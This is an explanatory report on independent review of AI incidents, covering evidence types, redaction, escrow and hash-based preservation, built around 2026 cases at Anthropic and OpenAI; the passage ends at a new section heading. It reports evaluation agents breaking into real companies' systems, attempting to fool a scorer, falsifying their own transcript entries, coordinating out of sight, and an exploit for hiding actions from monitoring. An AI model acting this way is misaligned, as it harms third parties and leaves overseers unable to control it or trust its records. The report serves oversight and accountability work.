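# Escrowed and redacted evidence in AI incident review

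## What an AI incident record contains, and why it is not simply published

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The company that built the system (the developer) usually holds most of the material that could explain the incident, including stored transcripts, system logs, prompts, saved copies of the model, monitoring alerts and messages among staff. Developers publish little of this incident record, often for good reasons. Independent incident review works around this by having an outside person or body (the reviewer) examine the record in confidence, reach its own conclusions, and publish them with as much of the evidence as the developer, the law and ordinary caution allow.

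In one 2026 incident, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.7 a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In this case the text was the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the practice system, the model found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It broke in, downloaded every user's email address, pulled chat histories and deleted an account.

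An outsider would need more than a list of the model's actions to learn why it attacked the site. In its reasoning text, the model had noted that the site was real, and had carried on because the site was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched. Anthropic tested that explanation by re-running the model from points in the transcript with the evidence altered. With nothing altered, the model acted against the site in 69% of re-runs. Adding a domain record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Evidence that access was forbidden therefore changed the model's behavior far more than evidence that the site was real. Nobody could have learned this from a news report of the attack, or even from the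 transcript alone.

### What each kind of record can settle

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions with software tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents involving agents into three groups: how the developer built and trained the system, the circumstances in which the agent worked, and visible errors in how it read its situation or carried out its task. In the paper's classification, most kinds of record bear on only one group, but the agent's reasoning and actions bear on all three, so the transcript, which records both, is the natural place to begin.

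A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results in one run. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. A reviewer can use a transcript to establish what the agent did, in what order, and what reasons it gave. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, argues for keeping a record of the whole run, including the reasoning, partly because an attacker's planted instructions may be in the agent's context only briefly and leave no trace afterwards.

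A model's stated reasons should be read with care, though. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning generally described the internet around it as a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted this description and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In early September Anthropic took that back. Its researchers had shown each tool output from the run, one at a time, to fresh instances of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concedes that it should not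 have made such strong claims about what the model believed from what the model wrote.

Transcripts from ordinary use contain whatever users typed, including a lot of personal data. The model's hidden chain of thought is commercially sensitive, since a rival with enough of it could train its own model to reason in the same way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) therefore suggests giving outsiders access to the chain of thought only for a fixed period and in limited volume, which makes it harder to extract in bulk.

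Tool-call logs hold each command or request that the agent sent to other software, together with the reply. Network logs hold the traffic between machines. Reviewers can use both to establish what the agent touched and whom to warn. The victims may well be unaware of an intrusion, as were the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30. Finding the right logs is also hard. A first search, over about 141,000 evaluation runs, missed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A log of a successful break-in also contains working passwords, the victim's data and, in effect, instructions for repeating the break-in. In July Anthropic promised to release one transcript, from the PyPI incident, and withheld the others to protect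 the affected organisations.

Prompts and settings show what the agent was told and how it was configured. In all four Anthropic incidents, the prompt included a statement that there was no internet access but no list of the systems the agent was allowed to attack. The record also needs the model version and sampling settings, because nobody can reproduce a run without them. Developers guard their standing instructions, and guard the code that filters the model's inputs and outputs even more closely, because both are proprietary and both are less effective as defences once attackers have read them.

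EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, illustrates how this secrecy limits what investigators can learn. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's surrounding software had neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To settle that question and judge whether the patch was adequate, investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the change log of the defences. The same material would be useful to another attacker.

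A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its development. It lets a reviewer examine what the model tends to do, as well as what it did once. An internal Anthropic research model broke into a stranger's system, then noted in its reasoning that the company was real and stopped. The July account treated this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may well have been lucky. Re-runs have weaknesses too, because the simulated replies never quite match the original environment and a run that starts midway inherits the misbehaviour already in the transcript. Checkpoints are also among the most valuable things a developer owns, and a model stripped of its safeguards can be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists leaks, theft and sabotage among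 the risks of giving outsiders deep access.

Training data and training records can help show where a model's tendency came from. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of episodes, concentrated in certain computer-operation tasks, some of which had no working solution. The company does not regard this as a root cause. Developers have several reasons to keep training data secret. The mix of data is a competitive secret, and the data may include personal information, dangerous technical material, or copyrighted text that exposes the developer to lawsuits.

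Monitoring alerts help a reviewer work out whether anyone could have known in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that a security tool had raised an alert about related activity on June 27, and that on-call staff traced it to a test run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Publishing alerts is risky because a list of what a monitor catches helps people evade it, and a list of what it misses helps them even more. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says that it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

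Staff messages help show who knew about a problem and what they decided. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of that activity. A reviewer would look for the reason in the messages sent between those dates. Those messages also name individuals, may contain legal advice, and may help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of a danger and carried on.

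The reasons for secrecy often apply to the best evidence. METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has a bracketed note in place of some context on how OpenAI trained and used the research model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI removed that context as intellectual property. Yet one researcher had told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another. The training details that a company protects as trade secrets are also the most direct evidence of whether other models will behave the same way.

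Anthropic chose to publish a comparable passage. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It released the version without the exercises, which its employees found more usable. Anthropic now says that removing them was a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. That admission is useful to competitors and to anyone who wants to know how such a model came to be released.

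### Who sees how much

At the narrowest level of disclosure, only the developer reads the record. The developer knows its own systems best but, according to Ezell and colleagues, has poor incentives to share some of its findings.

At the next level of access, a reviewer reads the full record. Anthropic has agreed to this with METR for its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits employees to share confidential information. What the full record includes depends on the review's scope, meaning the questions, dates, systems and people it may cover. For the Hugging Face review, OpenAI set the dates at June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also depends on the custodian, whoever physically holds the original. OpenAI was the custodian in that review,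 and METR could not search the company's infrastructure directly. It had to request datasets, which OpenAI then supplied.

A more cautious developer gives the reviewer a redacted record. Redaction removes or masks part of a document and leaves the rest readable, for example by blacking out the password in a log entry but not the command. De-identification has the narrower aim of changing data so that nobody can reasonably work out who the people in it are. Replacing each user's name with a random code is seldom enough, because the remaining details may still point to one person.

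Removing the chain of thought from a transcript can make an incident easier or harder for a reviewer to detect. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about half with it removed, apparently because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless. In the internal research model's run, the reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm there. Human reviewers might do better, but METR also relied on AI agents to read most of its transcripts, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the agents' analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A reviewer would therefore benefit from seeing transcripts both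 with and without the reasoning.

A regulator may be able to demand information that a developer would not volunteer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. By contrast, Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman, complained to The Indian Express that reporting incidents like OpenAI's was still voluntary. The public is last in line and usually gets a narrative with excerpts, though Anthropic went further when it released the Mythos 5 transcript.

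Escrow can postpone some of these decisions. The developer leaves a sealed copy with a neutral party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. For example, a trustee might hold an encrypted checkpoint and hand over the key if a regulator opens an inquiry. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and barred researchers from using it, so METR could not query it. This was not escrow, because the sealed copy stayed with OpenAI, the company under review.

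### The reviewer's copy and the public copy

A "redacted review" can mean that the developer redacted what the reviewer read or what the reviewer published. Redacting what the reviewer reads can make the conclusions wrong without anyone outside noticing. If only the published report is redacted, the conclusions are as sound as they were, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

In the Hugging Face review, METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. OpenAI attested that these were unredacted, and the reviewers noticed no evidence to the contrary. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over a hundred passages of reasoning word for word. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public report, and the reviewers paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. The public report opens with a redaction statement, a published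 sentence on whether anything important to the conclusions is missing. It said that nothing important was missing except where the text noted it.

The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. According to The Straits Times, the reviewers had no independent right to disclose those redactions, so readers cannot tell from the summary how much OpenAI removed.

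## The outside investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026

Three researchers carried out the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk were from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's San Francisco offices between July 29 and August 16, 2026. Their 91-page report, published on August 26, describes the terms of the review and shows fairly precisely what outsiders could and could not learn under a voluntary arrangement.

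The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI was running in July. Each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. Some of the tasks had no solution, and on July 8 agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and tried to fool it. METR concluded that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. By OpenAI's account, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded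 four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

### Seven questions

A week after that announcement, METR said independent researchers should lead investigations of such incidents or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and study the training data to trace the misbehavior to its causes. On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower review. OpenAI (2026) announced it that day and promised that METR and Redwood would publish its terms.

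The agreement consisted of seven questions METR could ask: which models took part and whether OpenAI was already using them internally, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The first six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

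That last question was reasonable, although a yes would shift some of the blame from the models to the test. METR's answer was largely yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs have no solution by the permitted route, and agents given impossible tasks tend to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

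The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior had arisen in training. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its remediation plans. METR could not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. For judging whether this could happen again, the excluded questions matter at least as much as the seven included.

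OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and July 13 as the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR's transcripts supported the second date, but checking the first was out of scope. In practice the window was even shorter, because virtually every transcript dated from July 7 or later. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and between July 13 and July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The public depends largely on what OpenAI has chosen to report about both episodes.

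METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI raised the reviewers' usage limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also switched off cybersecurity filters that had been interfering with the work. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

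OpenAI had locked away the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not query it. METR therefore could not do re-runs like those Anthropic did after its own incidents, and had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote.

The reviewers could read the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises, so they could not go back to the data to check details when writing elsewhere. They found one of the agents' most ambitious experiments on the scorer late in the investigation and never learned how it ended. They included another episode without being sure that the agent had done what it promised. Time on site was also short. The reviewers ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts but did not have time to absorb much of the results from three of them.

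### Three visits

OpenAI initially invited the reviewers for two days. They started on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a reconstruction of part of the message board, containing about 150,000 entries. At their request, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, most of which were fragments of files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on August 1, the reviewers wrote that they could draw no confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had assembled the data or how complete it was.

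On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a wider set of data. It also offered to proceed with the data it had if it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted this offer, explaining that reconstructing the complete record would take substantially longer, and invited the team back on August 5 and 6 to ask about the existing data and continue the analysis.

On this second visit the reviewers learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts, which then numbered about 285, by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. They sorted the board's messages into basic types and got a better idea of how the agents had reasoned about ethics, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They also tried to trace a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the reviewers' transcripts.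 OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

A report published at that point would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity. METR would have disclosed the gap, as it did in its August 7 draft, but could not have known what the missing activity was. On August 12, OpenAI told METR about the 30% figure and offered access to a more complete data set it had collected. OpenAI deserves credit for that, because METR had no right to the data and had already agreed to do without it. But this also shows how much the quality of the review depended on OpenAI's willingness to continue.

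On the third visit, August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. This time it had selected them with a simple search for agents that had come into contact with the main message board during the week of the attack. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300 transcripts. METR was satisfied that they covered the vast majority of the activity within scope.

The new data changed the reviewers' account of the incident. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' collective aims had "shifted greatly" during the last visit. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, Cotra said that the reviewers learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day on site. Until then they had thought that PHASEONE,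 a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in some large project. It was the name of a very important agent that had given the others hundreds of assignments. The reviewers also learned on this visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

The way OpenAI chose the earlier transcripts probably explains a good deal of this. A search for signs of an intrusion finds agents in the middle of one, but is less likely to find the preceding days of work on fooling the scorer or the agents that organised it. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and its staff may well have thought the reviewers would most want these transcripts. But a reviewer who sees only what the developer considers relevant is likely to end up with the developer's idea of what happened.

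With the fuller record, METR could offer provisional answers about motive. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human and none that had tried.

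### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI and METR agreed at the start that the reviewers could publish the broad scope and terms of the engagement, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI commented on drafts in four rounds between August 2 and August 24. Besides redacting information, it gave feedback that led the reviewers to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but acknowledges that its desire to keep companies willing to invite outside reviewers influenced some of its editing.

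When OpenAI removed something, OpenAI and METR tried to agree on a note telling readers about the removal. Some of these notes are informative. OpenAI withheld figures on how often the agents' workspaces had restarted and wiped recent activity, and METR wrote that it did not think the missing details were material to understanding the incident. METR also warned that it might have rounded the published counts in a way it was "intentionally not describing". Elsewhere, readers learn only that OpenAI removed part of an agent's name, or some detail about the length of the transcripts, as intellectual property.

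The redaction statement on the first page was a backstop in case the two sides could not agree on how to describe a removal. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important without a note in the text, the reviewers could have used the statement to tell readers that something was missing. The published statement covers only information "important to our conclusions", and those conclusions could address only the seven questions. The report could therefore omit a fact relevant to preventing the next incident, for example, without making the statement false.

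A separate restriction limited the public report to thirty quotations from the raw chain of thought, while the private report had more than a hundred. The reviewers paraphrased other passages, using angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. They left out one passage, in which an agent considered whether a technique for faking results would fool the scorer, because it was not among the thirty quotations and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

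Readers can check one of the paraphrases, because OpenAI's blog post of the same day appears to include the original. In both versions, an agent considers looking for bugs that would help another agent but not itself. METR's paraphrase says this "might free other agents' time", while the original reads "collective may yield generic route if someone frees time", which could mean that the plan works only if somebody has time to spare. On either reading the agent was thinking about the group, and the reviewers could hardly have conveyed that better without quoting the passage. But OpenAI evidently did not need to keep anything in the passage secret. A quota makes sense if the danger is that rivals will train their models on raw reasoning in bulk, but it is hard to see what a rival could learn from a hundred short passages that it could not learn from thirty.

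### Two reports on one day

OpenAI published its own technical report, also on August 26. It had seen METR's drafts and acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming anything in it was outside the scope of METR's review. The two accounts agree on the main points, including the impossible tasks, the message board and the mistaken idea of how the scorer worked. This agreement is some reassurance, but less than two independent investigations would have given.

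OpenAI and METR differ in emphasis on whether the agents showed any restraint. OpenAI's blog post gives several examples of agents that declined to take part or argued against a particular tactic, as evidence that some ethical boundaries could remain active. METR also found such cases, including a veto on sending a deceptive email, but its figures on how many agents joined, and how few thought of telling a human, make them look like exceptions. An outside reviewer is useful in cases like this, where the examples the developer chose are true but don't show readers how common the behavior was.

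OpenAI's account is the only one available on the questions that METR could not ask. OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to a training run that contributed to the research model, in which elaborate cheating became more common and the training process then reinforced it. OpenAI also believes that agents began contacting one another without permission because it had trained models to work together in other settings. These explanations are plausible, and OpenAI is frank about its own part in the problem.

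OpenAI's claims about safeguards are more favorable to the company. It ran these tests without the protections it uses in its public products. It reports that the standing instructions and surrounding software in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also reports that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If these figures are right, the attack is stronger evidence of careless testing than of a problem with the models that customers use. METR thought that one of the missing protections, a filter on hacking activity, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it could not test even that. A second review could usefully start with these claims, since much of OpenAI's case that it can safely resume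 its research depends on them.

### Precedent or exception

METR wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and that bringing in outsiders while the company's own investigation was still going on set "an excellent precedent". In a statement reported by The New York Times, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the collaboration had set an important precedent for the industry, and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations.

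According to Fortune (2026), the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read the records. The comparison overstates the loss of evidence. OpenAI had encrypted the research model rather than destroyed it, and it reports that it preserved the compromised package server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5. However, the investigators could not access much of this evidence. Wildeford's point about the lack of time is harder to dispute. The team had needed AI agents to do so much of the reading that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

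Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders at all, and described the three reviewers as among the most respected people in their field. They objected that a company with a great deal at stake had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw, and that the same would be true next time. Cotra largely agreed, writing after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in the New York Times report that the review had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably revealed more about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

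These criticisms concern the questions METR could ask, and they give little reason to doubt its answers. No critic has pointed to a finding that OpenAI got METR to suppress or reverse, and much of the report is uncomfortable for the company. OpenAI may still have removed something unwelcome, but the reviewers would have had to go along with it while signing a statement to the contrary. OpenAI could more easily avoid unwelcome findings by keeping the subject out of scope.

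By September, outside researchers had reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website, and had suggested that the company knew of this by June. In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the company had learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. The office also asked what part the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's board, had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with independent auditors. METR's report does not mention the committee. In the House, Suhas Subramanyam has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight.

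Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the idea that intellectual property explained the limits. Khlaaf argued in the New York Times report that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also guard their designs, and that AI companies could provide similar access.

In November OpenAI announced a new round of outside assessments by METR and three other research groups. The terms, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), give some indication of how strong a precedent the summer investigation set. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) One of the groups, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, much longer than the six days allowed in the summer. However, OpenAI will select the staff whom Apollo may interview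 and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed in September to giving assessors access like an employee's. In October METR had published another proposal for how outsiders should assess a developer's agents. OpenAI stated in a footnote that METR's own assessment would be less expansive than that proposal, as it had been in July.

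## Keeping the original record: preservation, hashes and escrow

Weeks after the events, OpenAI assembled much of the material that the outside reviewers read in the summer of 2026. The reviewers had few ways to tell whether any of it had changed in the meantime. A developer can remove most of that doubt by taking five steps before anyone redacts anything. It stops routine deletion, copies the material, computes a hash of the copy (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), gets an outsider to date the hash, and deposits a copy beyond its own control. The first four steps take little effort. The fifth is harder, and there is no public sign that any AI developer has taken it after an incident.

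### Stopping deletion

Companies routinely delete data, mostly for good reasons. Logging systems overwrite old entries to save space, chat tools delete messages after a set time, and privacy policies limit how long a company may keep what its users typed. The first step is therefore to tell staff to switch off these processes for anything that may bear on the incident. Lawyers call this instruction a legal hold.

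In a letter of August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material about the Hugging Face attack and related matters. The categories included records of the intrusion, staff complaints about safeguards, and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. The letter warned of sanctions for spoliation (destroying or altering evidence). The demand was broad, but it came two weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. It also left OpenAI in charge of the evidence and did not ask for hashes or a deposited copy.

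Some records need to be secured before a preservation letter arrives. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post that its author calls an early-stage proposal, would reserve the first six hours for securing logs, noting the exact model versions and saving the full sequence of prompts and outputs. Interpretation would come afterwards, because a company under commercial pressure may settle on an explanation early and then lose interest in records that don't fit it.

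The OpenAI incident suggests that recent activity and the times of individual actions are among the first records to be lost. METR believed that it had only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because restarts of the agents' workspaces had wiped recent activity from the transcripts. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within its time and computing constraints. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and METR used them to check its estimates for the rest. Recording the time of each action as it happens takes almost no resources.

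Other evidence was on third-party services, where OpenAI could not order anyone to keep it. The agents had used paste sites, short-lived tunnels and a stranger's account at a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI preserved the files from that account while removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own break-in, which was one of the main clues that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

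Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI says that rebuilding the package server in early July had the side effect of clearing the agents' message board. The storage that the company had preserved may now hold the only full copy of what the agents wrote there before July. After the alert of July 19, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. A security team should not leave intruders in place for a reviewer's benefit, but it can copy each disk before wiping it, and copy a machine's working memory before switching it off, which erases that memory.

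### Fixing the copy in time

The copy should be bit-for-bit exact, and investigators should work on duplicates of it. Whoever makes it should record when, from which machine and with what tool. The date can matter a good deal. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package server, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had, because every attempt it saw had failed, but it had no transcripts from the later period and could not rule it out, whereas a copy from July 13 would have settled the question.

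The next step is to hash the record, usually with SHA-256, a public method that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. Because the string does not reveal the file, a developer can publish the hash of a confidential record on the day of the incident.

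A hash kept only by the developer proves little, since the developer could edit the file and compute a new one. Somebody else has to hold the original hash, with a date. A timestamping service will do this by signing the hash together with the current time, without seeing the file. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that seals the records of agent runs and adds such a timestamp to each run. The paper traces the practice of linking hashes to prove when a document existed back to Haber and Stornetta.

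An agent's log grows while the agent works, so its hash must be updated as rows are added. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each row contains the hash of the previous row. Editing an old row breaks its link to the next, and a checking program reports the first broken link. But someone with full control of the log can rewrite all of it and recompute every hash. The only defence is to keep the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach.

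This danger is realistic when the log records an AI agent's actions. On July 13, OpenAI's agents obtained the package server's signing key, which let them forge administrator credentials that the server accepted. If the key protecting the logs had been on the same server, the agents could have forged the logs too. *NovaFabric* describes an older technique, from Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, that keeps an intruder from altering entries written before the break-in undetected.

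### A hash tree over four log entries

A single hash can verify only the complete file. If the developer blacks out even one password, the redacted file has a different hash, and readers can't check it against the original hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this problem by hashing each entry separately, then hashing those hashes together in pairs until one, the root, is left.

Suppose an agent opened four customer accounts, and the log has the account number at each step: 12, 45, 30 and 88. SHA-256 is too laborious to do by hand, so this example uses a toy method that combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 31 and the second by 17, adding the results, and keeping the last three digits. Each entry also has a salt, a random number stored beside it.

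| Entry | Salt | Account | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 | 12 | 31 × 507 + 17 × 12 = 15,921 | 921 |
| 2 | 164 | 45 | 31 × 164 + 17 × 45 = 5,849 | 849 |
| 3 | 832 | 30 | 31 × 832 + 17 × 30 = 26,302 | 302 |
| 4 | 293 | 88 | 31 × 293 + 17 × 88 = 10,579 | 579 |

Joining the first two hashes gives 31 × 921 + 17 × 849 = 42,984, whose last three digits are 984. Joining the last two gives 31 × 302 + 17 × 579 = 19,205, whose last three digits are 205. Joining the two results gives 31 × 984 + 17 × 205 = 33,989, so the root is 989. The developer publishes the root with a date.

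Months later the developer releases the log, but the third account number, 30, would identify a customer. The developer blacks out that number and its salt and prints their hash, 302, instead. A reader can compute 921, 849 and 579 from the visible entries, take 302 as given, and combine the four hashes into 984 and 205, then those two into 989. Since this matches the published root, the three visible entries are the ones the developer fixed at the start. If the developer had changed the last account from 88 to 89, the result would have been 902. The reader also knows that an entry is hidden and where it belongs. A court that later receives the account number and its salt can confirm that they produce 302.

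The salt matters because log entries are short. Without it, the third hash would be 17 × 30 = 510, and anyone could try account numbers until one gave 510. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because a computer can quickly hash every account number a company has ever issued, or every name in its staff directory. With a secret salt, 302 could mean account 30 with salt 832 or account 12 with salt 358, and some salt fits every other account as well. Each entry needs its own salt, because a reader who learned a shared one from a visible entry could use it to guess the hidden ones. The IETF's *RFC 9901*, an internet standard for signed credentials that let the holder reveal only some details, requires a salt for the same reason.

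The toy method has a flaw that SHA-256 lacks. Account 12 with salt 358 gives the same hash, so a dishonest developer could later produce that pair and claim the agent had opened account 12. Chameleon hashes deliberately allow such swaps by whoever has a secret key, and *NovaFabric* discusses such methods as a way to remove data from a sealed record. They seem a poor choice for incident evidence, because a hash gives an outsider little assurance if the developer can change the contents without changing the hash.

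In practice, the standard method also puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry, according to software notes on docs.rs, a site that hosts programmers' documentation. Proofs stay short even for large logs. To check that the fourth entry above belongs to the log, a reader needs only two other hashes, 302 and 984. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging agents' actions, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof. The same paper notes that hash trees already protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The IETF standard for those certificate logs also provides for consistency proofs, which let an outsider check that entries have only been added to a log since an earlier date.

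How useful hashing is for redaction depends on how finely the developer divides the log. If one entry holds both a command and a password, hiding the password hides the command too, so it is better to hash the parts separately. A paraphrase can't be checked against a hash. Readers of METR's report could in principle have verified its thirty direct quotations against a published root hash, but not the passages OpenAI required it to paraphrase.

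Hashing can also work with privacy rules that require deletion. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each row and erases them after a set period, but keeps the row and its hash. The log records the erasure. Nobody can then recover the personal data, but it is still possible to prove that the event happened and what its outcome was.

### What a matching hash leaves open

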